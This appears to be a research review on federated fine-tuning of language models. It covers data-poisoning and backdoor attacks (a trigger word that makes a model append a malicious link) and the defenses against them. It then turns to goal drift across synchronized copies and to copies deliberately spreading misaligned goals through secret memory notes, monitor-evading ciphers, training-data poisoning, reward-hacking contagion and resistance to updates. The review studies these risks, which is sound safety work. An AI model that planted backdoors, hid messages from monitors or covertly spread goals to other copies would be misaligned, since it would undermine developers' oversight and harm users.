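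A classifier can detect a malicious update that distance comparisons miss. Suppose an adapter has 3.4 million weights, and honest updates vary independently in each weight with standard deviation $\sigma$. A malicious update has the same variation plus a shift of $0.1\sigma$ in every weight. Its squared distance from an honest update is only 0.5% larger than the squared distance between two honest updates. An honest update that is 1% longer than the others has squared distances about 1% larger, so it looks more suspicious by distance than the malicious one. But if the direction of the shift is known, a classifier can add up all 3.4 million small differences. Along that direction, the malicious update is $0.1\sqrt{3{,}400{,}000}$, or about 184, standard deviations from the honest ones.

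Ye and colleagues' explanation therefore seems right about rules that compare updates with one another, but wrong if it means that the server could never tell the updates apart. Knowing the direction beforehand is hard because the classifier needs examples of the kind of harm it is supposed to catch. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier trained for one base model may work badly on another. The clients must also start from the same adapter weights as the classifier's training examples did.

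The best version is also weak because it relies on each client to train a second adapter, which the server uses only for inspection. This works when a client's data is poisoned, but an attacker who controls the client could presumably train the second adapter on harmless data and send a clean result.

Adapters also give attackers an opening that ordinary updates don't. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* that a server that checks the $A$ and $B$ grids separately can miss a harmful change in their product.

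### Repairing the shared model after merging

Ye and colleagues proposed repairing the merged adapter rather than changing how updates are merged, so the server doesn't need to identify malicious clients. After the last round, the server trains the adapter for 500 steps on 1,000 examples of its own. Some of these pair harmful requests with refusals, and the others pair ordinary requests with helpful answers so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

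They tried three sources for the examples. In the runs with LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, the results were:

| | Rule-based | MD-Judge | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the attack | 49.8 | 26.0 | 4.14 |
| Repair with an existing dataset | 68.7 | 44.2 | 4.11 |
| Repair with examples from another language model | 77.3 | 84.2 | 4.23 |
| Repair with examples from the merged model itself | 62.7 | 72.9 | 3.73 |

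The third source is the merged model itself, which is surprising because it had just been through the attack. To get refusals from it, the server adds a note to each harmful request, marking it as dangerous and asking for a safe response. The model could evidently still refuse when reminded to, and training on those refusals restored much of its tendency to refuse.

When the repair used examples from another model, the MD-Judge score was 84.2, well above the 66.2 that the shared model reached with no attackers. This comparison slightly overstates the repair, because a good part of the improvement came from safety training that the model had never had. The honest clients' conversations had taught the model little about safety, and the same repair raised an unattacked model's MD-Judge score with WildChat from 43.3 to 74.6. The repair still did much better than Krum, with rule-based scores between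 74 and 82, compared with 37 to 53 for Krum, when one to four of the ten clients were malicious.

Li and colleagues tried a similar repair, but it did more damage to the model's other abilities. After the run in which the malicious clients left after five rounds, three clients with safety data took over the training. Harmful answers fell below 10% within a few rounds, but one model, Llama-3.2-3B, lost up to 3% of its accuracy on medical questions and 20% on mathematics. Their safety data came from a collection of harmless conversations and lacked the ordinary requests that Ye and colleagues mixed in, which may explain the greater damage.

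This kind of repair covers only the behavior that the developer thought to include. Ye and colleagues knew what the attack was, and they tested their repair on the same general kind of harmful request that it trains the model to refuse. They also applied it only once, at the end of joint training. If copies were in use while learning, all of them would run the unrepaired model between rounds unless the server repeated the repair after every merge.

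### Poisoned data in honest clients

Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, tested an attack that plants examples in the data of honest clients. Ten honest clients fine-tuned Llama-2-7B or Vicuna-7B on factual questions for 100 rounds. The planted examples trained the model to end its answer with an invitation to click on a malicious link whenever the question contained a trigger. The trigger was either a nonsense string such as "tq" or the ordinary word "Firstly".

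When 10% of every client's data was poisoned, the backdoor worked on 93% to more than 99% of questions containing the trigger, depending on the model, dataset and trigger. Accuracy on normal questions changed very little. With 2% of the data poisoned, the backdoor still worked over 70% of the time.

The results were quite different when only some clients had poisoned data, which made up 10% of their examples. The backdoor worked less than 1% of the time with one affected client out of ten, and over 60% of the time with four.

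This seems to conflict with Ye and colleagues' result for one malicious client in ten, but the shares of bad training data were very different. Their malicious client had only harmful examples, so about 10% of all the training data was bad. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, one affected client makes only 1% of the data bad.

How the poisoned data is spread across clients also seems to matter. With four affected clients, 4% of all the data was poisoned, yet the backdoor was no more reliable than when 2% was spread evenly over all ten. Each additional poisoned example probably has less effect on a client, so the same number of examples has more effect when spread over more clients.

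Zhao and colleagues describe this in terms of a signal that survives averaging. An affected client's update is mostly ordinary learning with a small backdoor component added. The backdoor components of different clients all point in roughly the same direction, so averaging doesn't cancel them. To measure this, they take the average update of the affected clients, subtract the average update of the clean ones, and scale the difference to length 1. Call this direction $\hat{v}$. If $\Delta$ is the merged update and $P$ is the part of it that lies along $\hat{v}$, the strength of the signal is

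$$\frac{\|P\|^2}{\|\Delta - P\|^2}$$

In the experiments, this ratio rose quickly in the early rounds and then slowly declined. It declines because once the shared model has learned the backdoor, the poisoned examples produce little error, and the affected clients have little left to learn from them. Their updates then look like those of the other clients. A server that only starts comparing updates late in training may therefore find nothing unusual, even though the backdoor is fully in place.

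The ratio peaked earlier when more clients had poisoned data, and the peak was highest when about half the clients were affected. Zhao and colleagues attribute the lower ratio above half to their measurement, because too few clean clients are left for a reliable comparison.

### Why Krum stopped these backdoors

In this experiment, Krum kept the backdoor's success rate close to zero as long as fewer than half the clients had poisoned data, though it lowered ordinary accuracy by one or two points. It worked even with four affected clients out of ten, one more than its size condition allows. As expected, it failed once affected clients were the majority, because Krum selects the most typical update, which was then a poisoned one.

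At least three differences could explain why Krum worked here and not for Ye and colleagues. One is that Zhao and colleagues' server apparently received all ten updates in each round, while Ye and colleagues' server received three.

The two studies also used different kinds of client data. Zhao and colleagues divided each set of short factual questions among clients at random, so honest clients should have produced very similar updates. Ye and colleagues' honest clients had open-ended conversations on many topics, which makes a bad update harder to distinguish from honest ones.

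The attacks also differ in how much their updates resemble honest ones. Clean clients never learn to add a link after the word "Firstly", so this backdoor makes the poisoned updates different from the rest. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* reports the same effect with one malicious client out of four. Krum cut the backdoor's success rate from 94.9% to 6.4%, because the trigger changed the malicious update enough for Krum to reject it consistently. The median and the trimmed mean only cut it to 49.8%. An update that teaches a model to answer harmful requests in its usual helpful style is harder to distinguish from honest updates.

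Nobody seems to have varied these three things one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown. Having only three updates per round surely handicapped Krum. But several other rules failed in Li and colleagues' experiments even with all 15 clients taking part, so more updates alone would probably not have made the defenses that Ye and colleagues tested work.

Krum also depends on some clients being clean, because otherwise any update it picks contains the backdoor. In *ProtegoFed*, a second paper from the same group, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 10% of the data on each of the 25 clients. They tested four kinds of trigger on four sets of questions. The backdoor worked more than 90% of the time in 13 of the 16 combinations without any defense, 13 with the trimmed mean, and 12 with either Krum or the median.

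Their own defense checks the training data rather than the updates. Before training, each client computes how each of its examples would change the model and groups the examples that would change it in similar ways. The server combines summaries of the clients' main groups, which helps clients with a lot of poisoned data identify the clean group. The defense found 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples, and the backdoors stopped working entirely.

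It relies on the clients being honest and on the bad examples differing from the good ones. The second condition doesn't always hold when a model goes wrong by itself. For example, removing a few odd conversations would not have fixed Composer's bad behavior, because it came from the model's reward.

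## Whether synchronization corrects goal drift or spreads it

Synchronization could correct a copy whose goals have drifted, since each round overwrites it with the shared model. But it could also spread the drift, since the shared model contains part of what the drifted copy learned. Which happens depends mostly on whether the copies drift in the same direction.

### The case for correction

Suppose a hundred copies of an assistant each pick up a different bad habit in a week of work. One becomes curt with customers, and another pads its reports. Averaging the copies gives each habit a weight of 1/100, so every copy starts the next week from a model in which almost none of the habits are noticeable. Without synchronization, each copy would keep its own habit and might build on it.

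*An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests averaging on robot models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. Eight clients trained on five tasks each, and a server averaged their models every round. The researchers then swapped the positions of objects, so that a robot relying on memorized positions would fail. The best of the three models tested succeeded 43% of the time with averaging, against 23% when trained centrally on all the tasks. The paper's explanation is that each client could memorize only its own five layouts, and averaging kept what the eight clients' models shared and canceled the rest. The other two models succeeded less than 10% of the time with either method, and under normal conditions both did worse with averaging than with central training.

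The idea of controlling drift by replacing copies predates today's language models. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered software emulations of human brains, which an organization could copy as often as it liked. The organization would save one emulation's state and test copies of it thoroughly, using staged situations and direct inspection of the software. It would then run as many copies as it needed and, after a short period of work, replace each with a fresh copy of the saved state, "preventing ideological drift". Shulman thought this could staff a whole army or police force with stable, identical motives, for good or ill.

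In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that an organization would innovate much less if it kept returning to one version. Copies that have adapted to different jobs may be hard to merge into one mind, and the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. He also thought finding and removing differences in values could take a lot of resources.

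Federated averaging partly answers Hanson's objection because it merges what the copies learned. But it gives up the safety of Shulman's scheme, in which copies return to a fixed, tested state regardless of how they drifted or how many did. Averaging produces a new, untested state each round, and the next round's drift starts from there.

### Shared and peculiar drift

Let $d_i$ be how far copy $i$ moves in one unwanted direction during a round. This can be split into a shared part $s$, which is the same for all copies, and a peculiar part $e_i$, which belongs to copy $i$ alone:

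$$d_i = s + e_i$$

Suppose each copy's drift has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the drifts of any two copies have correlation $\rho$. The shared part then has variance $\rho\sigma^2$ and the peculiar part has variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. Averaging $n$ copies leaves $s$ as it was and divides the variance of the peculiar part by $n$, so the standard deviation of the average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

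| Correlation $\rho$ | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00σ | 0.32σ | 0.10σ | 0.03σ |
| 0.05 | 1.00σ | 0.38σ | 0.24σ | 0.23σ |
| 0.2 | 1.00σ | 0.53σ | 0.46σ | 0.45σ |
| 0.5 | 1.00σ | 0.74σ | 0.71σ | 0.71σ |

Even a weak correlation between the copies' drift removes most of the benefit of averaging many copies. At $\rho = 0.2$, averaging 100 copies reduces drift about as much as averaging five independent ones would, and averaging 1,000 reduces it barely more.

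The formula assumes that the shared part is as likely to point one way as the other. This is optimistic, because a flawed reward pushes the same way every time. If the reward moves every copy by $m$, the average also moves by $m$, however many copies there are.

The steady push matters more as the rounds add up, as it does with a persistent attacker. Suppose 100 copies drift randomly and independently, with standard deviation $\sigma$ per round, and nothing pulls them back. After 100 rounds, each copy will typically be about $10\sigma$ from its starting point if they never synchronize. If they synchronize every round, the shared model will have moved only about $1\sigma$ in that time. A steady push of $0.1\sigma$ per round on every copy moves them by $10\sigma$ whether or not they synchronize.

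Synchronization spreads drift when only some copies are under pressure to drift. Suppose 30 of the 100 copies work in sales and learn to mislead customers, while the other 70 do legal research. Averaging reduces the change in the sales copies to 30% of its original size, but it also applies that reduced change to the research copies, which had not learned to mislead anyone.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured a similar split in the errors of language models. They gave a model the same question many times and divided its error into bias, the part that is the same in every attempt, and variance, the part that changes between attempts. When they averaged groups of up to 32 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to difficult science questions, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the group size and the bias stayed the same. This is only a parallel to synchronization,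 because they averaged the answers of one fixed model rather than the weights of copies that had learned different things.

Their other main result favors synchronization. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance, so failures on long tasks looked more like accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks had well-specified objectives. They worry that bias would dominate as models improve if the training objective were wrong, as with Composer's flawed reward.

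### When most copies have drifted

Robust aggregation rules can't remove shared drift, because they side with the majority. Suppose some of ten copies have drifted by 1 in the same direction and the others haven't moved:

| Copies that drifted | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean, $f=3$ | Krum, $f=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
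| 9 of 10 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The robust aggregation rules work very well when a minority of copies have drifted. Once most copies have drifted, these rules are worse than plain averaging, because they discard updates from the copies that haven't drifted, which could have corrected the shared model.

The mathematical guarantees also hold when all copies drift together, so they can't be used to detect that drift. If all ten copies drift by exactly 1, the spread among honest copies is zero and every robust rule returns their average, which is 1. A developer who watches for disagreement between copies would find none.

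Methods designed to make merged models perform better can have the same weakness. Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026), in *Model soups need only one ingredient*, examined 2,415 pairs of image models fine-tuned from the same starting point. Merging tended to help when the two updates pointed in similar directions and to do harm when they didn't. The merging method they used, Model Stock, averages the two updates in each layer and multiplies the result by

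$$\frac{2\cos\alpha}{1+\cos\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle between them. If the two updates are at right angles, the factor is zero and the layer returns to its starting weights. If they are identical, the factor is 1 and the whole change stays. This would be excellent protection against peculiar drift in two copies, and none at all against shared drift.

### Merging misaligned models

Zhou and Rodolà (2026) ran the most direct experiment on this question in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*. They used models with emergent misalignment, broad harmful behavior that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. For instance, a model trained only on bad medical advice may also give harmful answers when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

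They took adapters that other researchers had trained on either bad medical advice or risky financial advice, for two base models, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. They then mixed pairs of adapters according to

$$\Delta W(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\Delta W_{\text{adapter}} + \lambda\,\Delta W_{\text{other}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the partner's share of the mixture. The partner was either the other misaligned adapter or a benign one trained on an unrelated task, which they rescaled to the same size. Another language model judged the merged model's answers to general questions and counted those that were coherent but misaligned.

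The table shows the percentage of broad misalignment that survived. 100% means the original adapter's rate of misaligned answers when the partner was benign, and the average of the two adapters' rates, weighted by their proportions in the mix, when the partner was misaligned.

| Partner's share $\lambda$ | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, benign partner | 78% | 62% | 37% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
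| Qwen, misaligned partner | 89% | 91% | 83% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Llama, benign partner | 77% | 45% | 19% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama, misaligned partner | 92% | 86% | 88% | 83% | 92% | 91% |

Mixing a misaligned adapter equally with a benign one halves the misaligned weight change but removes about 99% of the misaligned behavior. One drifted copy among ten would contribute only 10% of the mixture, so its broad misalignment should vanish in a single merge. Mixing two misaligned adapters equally preserved 92% to 95% of the misaligned behavior, even though one had learned from medical advice and the other from financial advice.

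The benign rows also suggest that plain averaging could reduce misalignment even when most copies have drifted. If seven of ten copies are misaligned in the same way and the other three have learned something harmless, the harmless share is 30%. At that share, only 37% of the misalignment survived in Qwen and 19% in Llama. The median or Krum might preserve all the misalignment. This extrapolates from merges of two adapters and assumes that the harmless copies have moved about as far as the misaligned ones.

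#### The narrow harm lasts longer

The narrow behavior the adapters were trained to produce faded more slowly than the broad misalignment. When the benign partner's share was 40%, the medical adapter on Qwen kept 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its tendency to give bad medical advice. Zhou and Rodolà compared the two in 28 combinations of adapter and mixing share. The narrow behavior survived significantly better in 22, and the broad misalignment in none. Two other benign partners, trained on mathematics and on retrieval, gave much the same result.

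A developer who checks a merged model with general questions could therefore find almost nothing wrong while the model still gives dangerous medical advice. Zhou and Rodolà conclude that merging makes a model look "safer than it is".

They traced the difference to redundancy. When they deleted a random 40% of an adapter's weight changes, about 20% to 30% of the narrow behavior survived, but at most about 10% of the broad misalignment did. The adapter apparently stores the narrow behavior in many overlapping ways, so it can lose more weights before that behavior disappears.

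Rescaling the partners to equal size made the comparison fair but made some of them weaker than they would be in practice. At its natural size, the retrieval adapter removed both kinds of misalignment with a share of only 10%. A few copies with strong, good training might therefore correct the shared model out of proportion to their number.

#### Abilities that merging can't assemble

Zhou and Rodolà also tested whether merging two models can create a behavior that neither has in full. They used activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. One oracle was trained to classify this activity, another to answer questions about hidden instructions, and a third on both tasks together. The third extracted a secret word from another model 23.7% of the time without being trained to do so. Neither of the first two exceeded 9.5%, and no merge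 of them exceeded 12.6%.

If two copies each learn half of a skill, averaging them won't necessarily produce the whole skill, whether the skill is dangerous or useful.

#### How far the result reaches

These were single merges of two adapters. Nobody had trained an adapter to survive merging, as an attacker might, and Zhou and Rodolà did not merge whole models. In a synchronized system, the merged model also returns to use and keeps learning. Each merge might remove one copy's broad misalignment but keep a tenth of that copy's weight change. If the same copy or a different one drifts the same way every round, and nothing reverses the drift, ten rounds would add up to the full change.

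The two kinds of bad advice in the experiment may also have been unusually similar. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, looked for the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to misalignment. In one model, the directions from training on medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity between the directions from medical advice and insecure computer code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned.

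If these similarities carried over to drift in the weights, the formula for two copies predicts that 94% of the drift would remain in the first case and 69% in the second. Copies that go wrong through very different work might therefore correct one another better than Zhou and Rodolà's adapters did. Many copies doing the same job would probably be more like the medical and financial pair.

Later training on good data might also repair the shared model, but the evidence for quick repair is weak. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Forty safe examples seemed enough to make a misaligned model behave well again, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of this rapid recovery disappeared.

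### Why copies might drift the same way

Copies of a model start each round with identical weights, so they have the same weaknesses. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, 2026) gave coding agents a rule to follow across 12 tasks, while comments in the code argued for breaking it. In one test, the rule favored speed and the comments favored security. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first, but was breaking it in all ten runs by the ninth task. It broke the rule far less when the rule favored security and the comments favored speed. Claude Haiku 4.5 also drifted mostly toward security or privacy in other tests, which suggests that agents drift toward values they already hold.

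In the same test, Grok Code Fast 1 broke the rule at every task in one of its ten runs and never broke it in the other nine. If this behavior had been in the weights, averaging each model's ten runs would have cut Grok's drift to a tenth and left GPT-5 mini's unchanged. But GPT-5 mini's runs all faced the same kind of comments, so their common direction came partly from those comments and not just from the model.

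In the earliest measurements, reported in *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), four models managed a simulated stock portfolio while receiving messages that encouraged a different goal. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models drifted by 0.51 to 0.93 when their assigned goal was profit and the messages favored lower emissions. With the goals reversed, they drifted by only 0.25 to 0.37. All the models drifted at least somewhat, but firmer instructions greatly reduced the drift, and the best model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for over 100,000 tokens.

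Newer models resist this kind of pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the stock-trading test with models from 2025 and found almost no drift over 30 steps. They then gave these models the full history of an older model that had already drifted and had them take over from it. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. A copy that takes over from another receives its history whole, so the history isn't diluted the way an averaged update is.

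In all three experiments, the drift was in the agent's context and would have disappeared when the session ended, but agents that learn can keep it in later sessions.

#### The same incentives at work

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that learning on the job is a new phase of training whose objective is to do well at whatever job the model has. Developers can remove training tasks that reward bad behavior before release, but they have much less control over a workplace. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and people who work in sales often get better at manipulation. A thousand copies in the same sales job would presumably all learn the same thing.

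The post also predicts that agents will reflect on their goals, for example when being helpful conflicts with being harmless, and will settle such conflicts by adopting simpler, more general values. Copies with the same weights and similar cases to think about might often reach the same conclusions, though the post doesn't say so.

Some agents already update themselves by rewriting their instructions, memory or stored procedures while their weights stay fixed. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested three models as personal assistants that learned this way from ordinary feedback. No user tried to corrupt them. In one example, feedback on an early task led an assistant to adopt a useful new rule, which later caused it to give out access information that the recipient didn't need. An otherwise identical assistant that hadn't updated itself kept the information private.

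The assistants that updated themselves completed more tasks in nearly every setting, but every model developed safety failures that its unchanged counterpart didn't have. Das and colleagues searched for such failures, revising the tasks until they found them, so the results show that ordinary feedback can cause these failures but don't measure how often it does. They also show that filtering is difficult because the same update can be both useful and harmful.

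In another experiment, such agents didn't recover by themselves. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports safety tests every 20 steps while agents did household and web tasks and reused their experience. With every underlying model, attacks on the agents became much more successful early on and stayed that way. Agents became even less safe in runs of over 800 steps. Ordinary work seems to undo very little of this drift, so $r$ in the earlier toy model is close to zero.

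The evidence therefore suggests that copies of one model in similar jobs would share much of their drift. But nobody seems to have measured $\rho$ for their weight updates, and the formula is very sensitive to it.

### Whether AI systems drift into misalignment at all

In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examine a stronger claim, which they call the Alignment Drift Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that an aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for alignment with fixed, imperfect tests.

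The argument for expecting goal drift to build up is that alignment is a very specific state, so random changes are more likely to lead away from it than toward it. Developers can correct the drift they detect, but the drift they miss accumulates.

Clymer and colleagues point out a weakness in this argument. A system that hides its misalignment well is also in a very specific state, so random changes should disturb it too. The hypothesis requires hidden misalignment to be much more common than alignment among the models that perform well, and a path from one to the other that doesn't hurt performance. As far as they know, nobody has tested either condition.

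Their evidence is mixed. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning is mostly benign, even though it wasn't trained to be harmless or honest. They also trained two models on neutral instructions and tested whether they would break the law to protect themselves. Llama-3-70B hardly changed, while GPT-4o-mini became more misaligned and then less so. They conclude that the hypothesis is probably false or won't cause problems in practice.

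One of their reasons is that systems that drift quickly get caught. They simulated 10,000 agents that drifted at different rates. Whenever an agent became detectably misaligned, they replaced it with a new one modeled on the remaining population. The slow drifters took over, so alignment declined more and more slowly. When slow drifters were rare at the start, much more misalignment built up before they took over. Synchronized copies would benefit less from this selection, because they start each round with the same weights and probably drift at similar rates.

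On the other hand, synchronization is well suited to correcting the random drift that the hypothesis describes. If there are far more ways to be misaligned than aligned, copies that drift at random should go wrong in different ways, and averaging them would cancel most of the drift. A shared incentive could cause drift even if the hypothesis is false. A commenter on the post argues that if a model becomes misaligned because developers reward it only for completing tasks, this is training on the wrong goal, not drift. Either way, the same reward would push every copy in the same direction, so averaging would not cancel the misalignment.

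Correcting drift that every copy shares requires a reference point outside the copies. Shulman's saved state is one, though returning to it discards what the copies learned. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests giving a model that learns on the job a small amount of character training every day before redeploying it. Because the developer chooses the training examples, this could correct the shared drift.

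## Copies that try to pass on their goals

The drift in the previous section spread by accident, because the merge passed on part of whatever a copy had learned. But a copy might also deliberately try to spread its goals to other copies. Alex Mallen described this possibility in *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, published in May 2025 by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

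Mallen's example is a model that sometimes objects to how its developer treats AI systems. A copy that reaches this view usually does something small, such as replacing filler text with more pleasant filler. But occasionally a copy leaves a prominent note in a memory that later copies will read, urging them to improve AI welfare. It does this secretly because it expects the developer to object to the cost. Over time, the concern might become strong enough for copies to try to take power over the developer, perhaps by poisoning the training data of future models. Mallen adds that the motive might be justified.

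The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A model can pass its safety tests and still pick up an unwanted value later, in some rare situation that the tests didn't include.
2. Most such values give a copy no reason to influence other copies. If it only wants to score well on its current task, it gains nothing when another copy cheats next week.
3. A copy with a long-term goal does gain from having others share it, because they can keep working toward the goal after its own session ends.
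4. It therefore has a reason to win over other copies, and each copy it wins over has the same reason to win over more.
5. Many long-term goals of this kind are dangerous.

A goal that arises very rarely could therefore become common. In *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, a May 2026 follow-up from Redwood Research, Mallen calls ambitious long-term goals "sticky". He considers this kind of spread the most plausible way for a model to end up consistently working against its developer in the near future. He still thought it quite unlikely with the models of the time, which were too unreliable and too poor at stealth and long-term planning.

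### Why the goals that spread aren't a random sample

The formula for shared and peculiar drift treats the copies' drifts as random draws, so a goal that one copy in a thousand picks up gets a weight of one in a thousand. If Mallen is right, that weight can be far too low when the copy tries to pass its goal on to other copies.

A toy model makes the difference clearer. Suppose each copy that holds a goal reaches $k$ new copies per round, a fraction $a$ of them adopt it, and resets remove a fraction $c$ of the existing holders. While holders are rare, their number is multiplied each round by

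$$1 + ka - c$$

With $k = 20$, $a = 0.05$ and $c = 0$, the number of copies that have the goal doubles every round. If one copy among 1,000 has it at the start, about 500 have it after nine rounds. If 50 copies have a habit of cheating that they never pass on, that number stays at 50, and by the sixth round more copies have the goal than the habit.

The motive to recruit mainly raises $k$, which may not be enough to spread the goal. If only 0.5% of the copies reached adopt the goal, about two copies hold it after nine rounds. If resets also remove half the holders every round, the goal dies out. Mallen's argument is mostly about why a copy would try to spread its goal, and much less about whether other copies would accept it.

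Spread may not require a motive. *Persona Parasitology*, a February 2026 essay, applies ideas from the biology of parasites to AI personas, the characters a chatbot can take on. According to the essay, selection acts on the pattern of information that gets copied, regardless of what the persona wants. A persona could be sincerely friendly and still belong to a pattern that spreads aggressively and harms people.

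### Averaged weights and shared memories

Weight averaging is a poor way for a copy to pass its goal to others, because merging dilutes the change to its weights. When Zhou and Rodolà merged a misaligned model with a benign one, almost none of the broad misalignment survived, even when the misaligned model made up half of the merge. Synchronization also overwrites the copy that had the goal, so there may be no copy left that would try again in the next round. A human attacker can try again, because the attacker's intentions aren't stored in the model.

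To get around the dilution, a copy would first have to break into the training system, then take control of the software that sends its update and use model replacement. Mallen expects AI systems to become capable of this sort of thing, but his examples are more direct. A copy with that much access might edit other copies' instructions or tamper with the servers that run them, without needing the merge.

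If a thousand copies read the same note in a shared text memory, each one gets the whole note, undiluted. Developers already use such channels. Coding agents working on one task may share a file of instructions, and Anthropic's Frontier Red Team gave 45 agents a forum for coordinating a search for software vulnerabilities.

Text has the advantage that people can read and delete it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) relies partly on this in assessing the model Claude Mythos Preview, whose copies could reach one another mainly through code, internal messages and other text. Anthropic thought somebody would probably find a large piece of harmful information if it spread to hundreds of copies over a few days. Copies could in principle encrypt their messages, but Anthropic considered this a low risk because recent models struggle to write complex ciphers that a monitor can't decode.

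Deleting a note may not help the copies that have already read it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which AI agents could see a record of their teammates' work. The programming exercises included a faulty automatic test, which the agents were told not to exploit. In one experiment, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only legitimate work, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026). When an AI reviewer rejected the cheats, 34% of agents still cheated.

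Vaid then gave agents a new problem and an empty record. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat in an earlier record cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose earlier record was empty. A developer who finds a bad note would therefore have to delete it and restart the copies that read it.

Text that a copy writes can also get into the weights. Mallen suggests that a developer might train its model every few days on recent code, conversations and events, so that it remembers them. If copies that learn separately all trained on the same documents, a copy that wrote some of them could influence every update at once. A robust aggregation rule wouldn't remove this influence, just as it didn't when Zhao and colleagues poisoned every client's data.

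#### Memories that are shared and unreadable

The 2026 series on continual learning that includes *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* is most worried about memories that many copies share and people can't read. A developer might build a memory bank that stores neural activations (the numbers a network computes as it works) and lets copies load them directly. This would combine the worst features of the other two channels:

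| Channel | What each copy gets from one copy among $n$ | Can people read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged weights | $1/n$ of its weight change | No |
| Shared text | The whole note | Yes |
| Shared bank of activations | The whole entry | Not directly |

If an agent's memory is text, a developer can look for signs that its goals have changed and notice when the same idea appears in many copies. The developer can also delete the agent's memories if it starts to behave too differently from the version that passed the tests. All of this is much harder when nobody knows what the memory entries mean.

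The post also describes how several problems could build on one another. A copy might pick up a bad goal that affects it only in certain situations, turn it into a general goal by reflecting on it, and then store the conclusion where every other copy will load it.

Text is riskier in one respect, because an agent that keeps everything it has learned in ordinary files could copy them and start new agents with the same personality elsewhere, without stealing any weights. According to the post, unreadable shared memories are still the greater concern.

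It describes AI companies as somewhat unlikely to publicly release agents with unlimited, unreadable updates, especially if readable memories work well enough for most jobs. They may not, as Mallen warns that keeping memories in text might make a system uncompetitive.

### Objections to Mallen's argument

One commenter on Mallen's post argues that training should already have filtered out these goals. Training and deployment both select for some behaviors over others, and the commenter expects selection among text memories to be gentler than reinforcement learning. If training hasn't produced power-seeking values, deployment probably won't either. Long-term goals are also at a practical disadvantage because a memory that helps with today's task can go through many rounds of selection before it's clear whether another one pays off after six months.

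A reply in the same discussion is that deployment gives a model more reason to think about the long term. Almost nothing a model does in a training exercise affects the world afterwards, but a deployed copy may be working on a project that later copies will continue. Suppose the copy is assigned to make progress on a research problem and finds an easy way to fake the results. It might predict that the next update will favor copies that fake results, and try to protect its goal from the update so that the real work can continue.

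Another reply is that if many copies specialize in different jobs, there are many chances for one to go wrong, and that one might then affect the rest.

The filtering objection does seem to be a reason to think dangerous goals are less likely to arise. It offers little reassurance once one has arisen, and the commenter concedes that the objection is weaker if a developer works hard against such goals during training but does nothing afterwards.

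The commenter also doubted that anyone could find a text that turns a current model into a schemer (a model that secretly works against its developer), even by searching for one deliberately. In a related search, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, had a language model repeatedly rewrite prompts and kept the ones that spread best among AI agents. In each test, six agents shared a coding project. One had the evolved prompt and could only send messages to the others. The researchers counted an agent as infected only if its memory file clearly advocated the new ideology at the end of the test.

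A prompt that promoted AI dominance over humans spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B or Gemini 3 Flash, but not among agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones, such as a devotion to whales. A brief warning in the agents' instructions made them almost completely immune. Ideas also spread much less when the first agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to pass them on.

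The commenter's doubt therefore looks reasonable for some models and too optimistic for others. But praising AI dominance in a memory file is very different from secretly working toward it. The researchers also planted both the ideology and the goal of spreading it, so the experiment doesn't show how often either would arise on its own.

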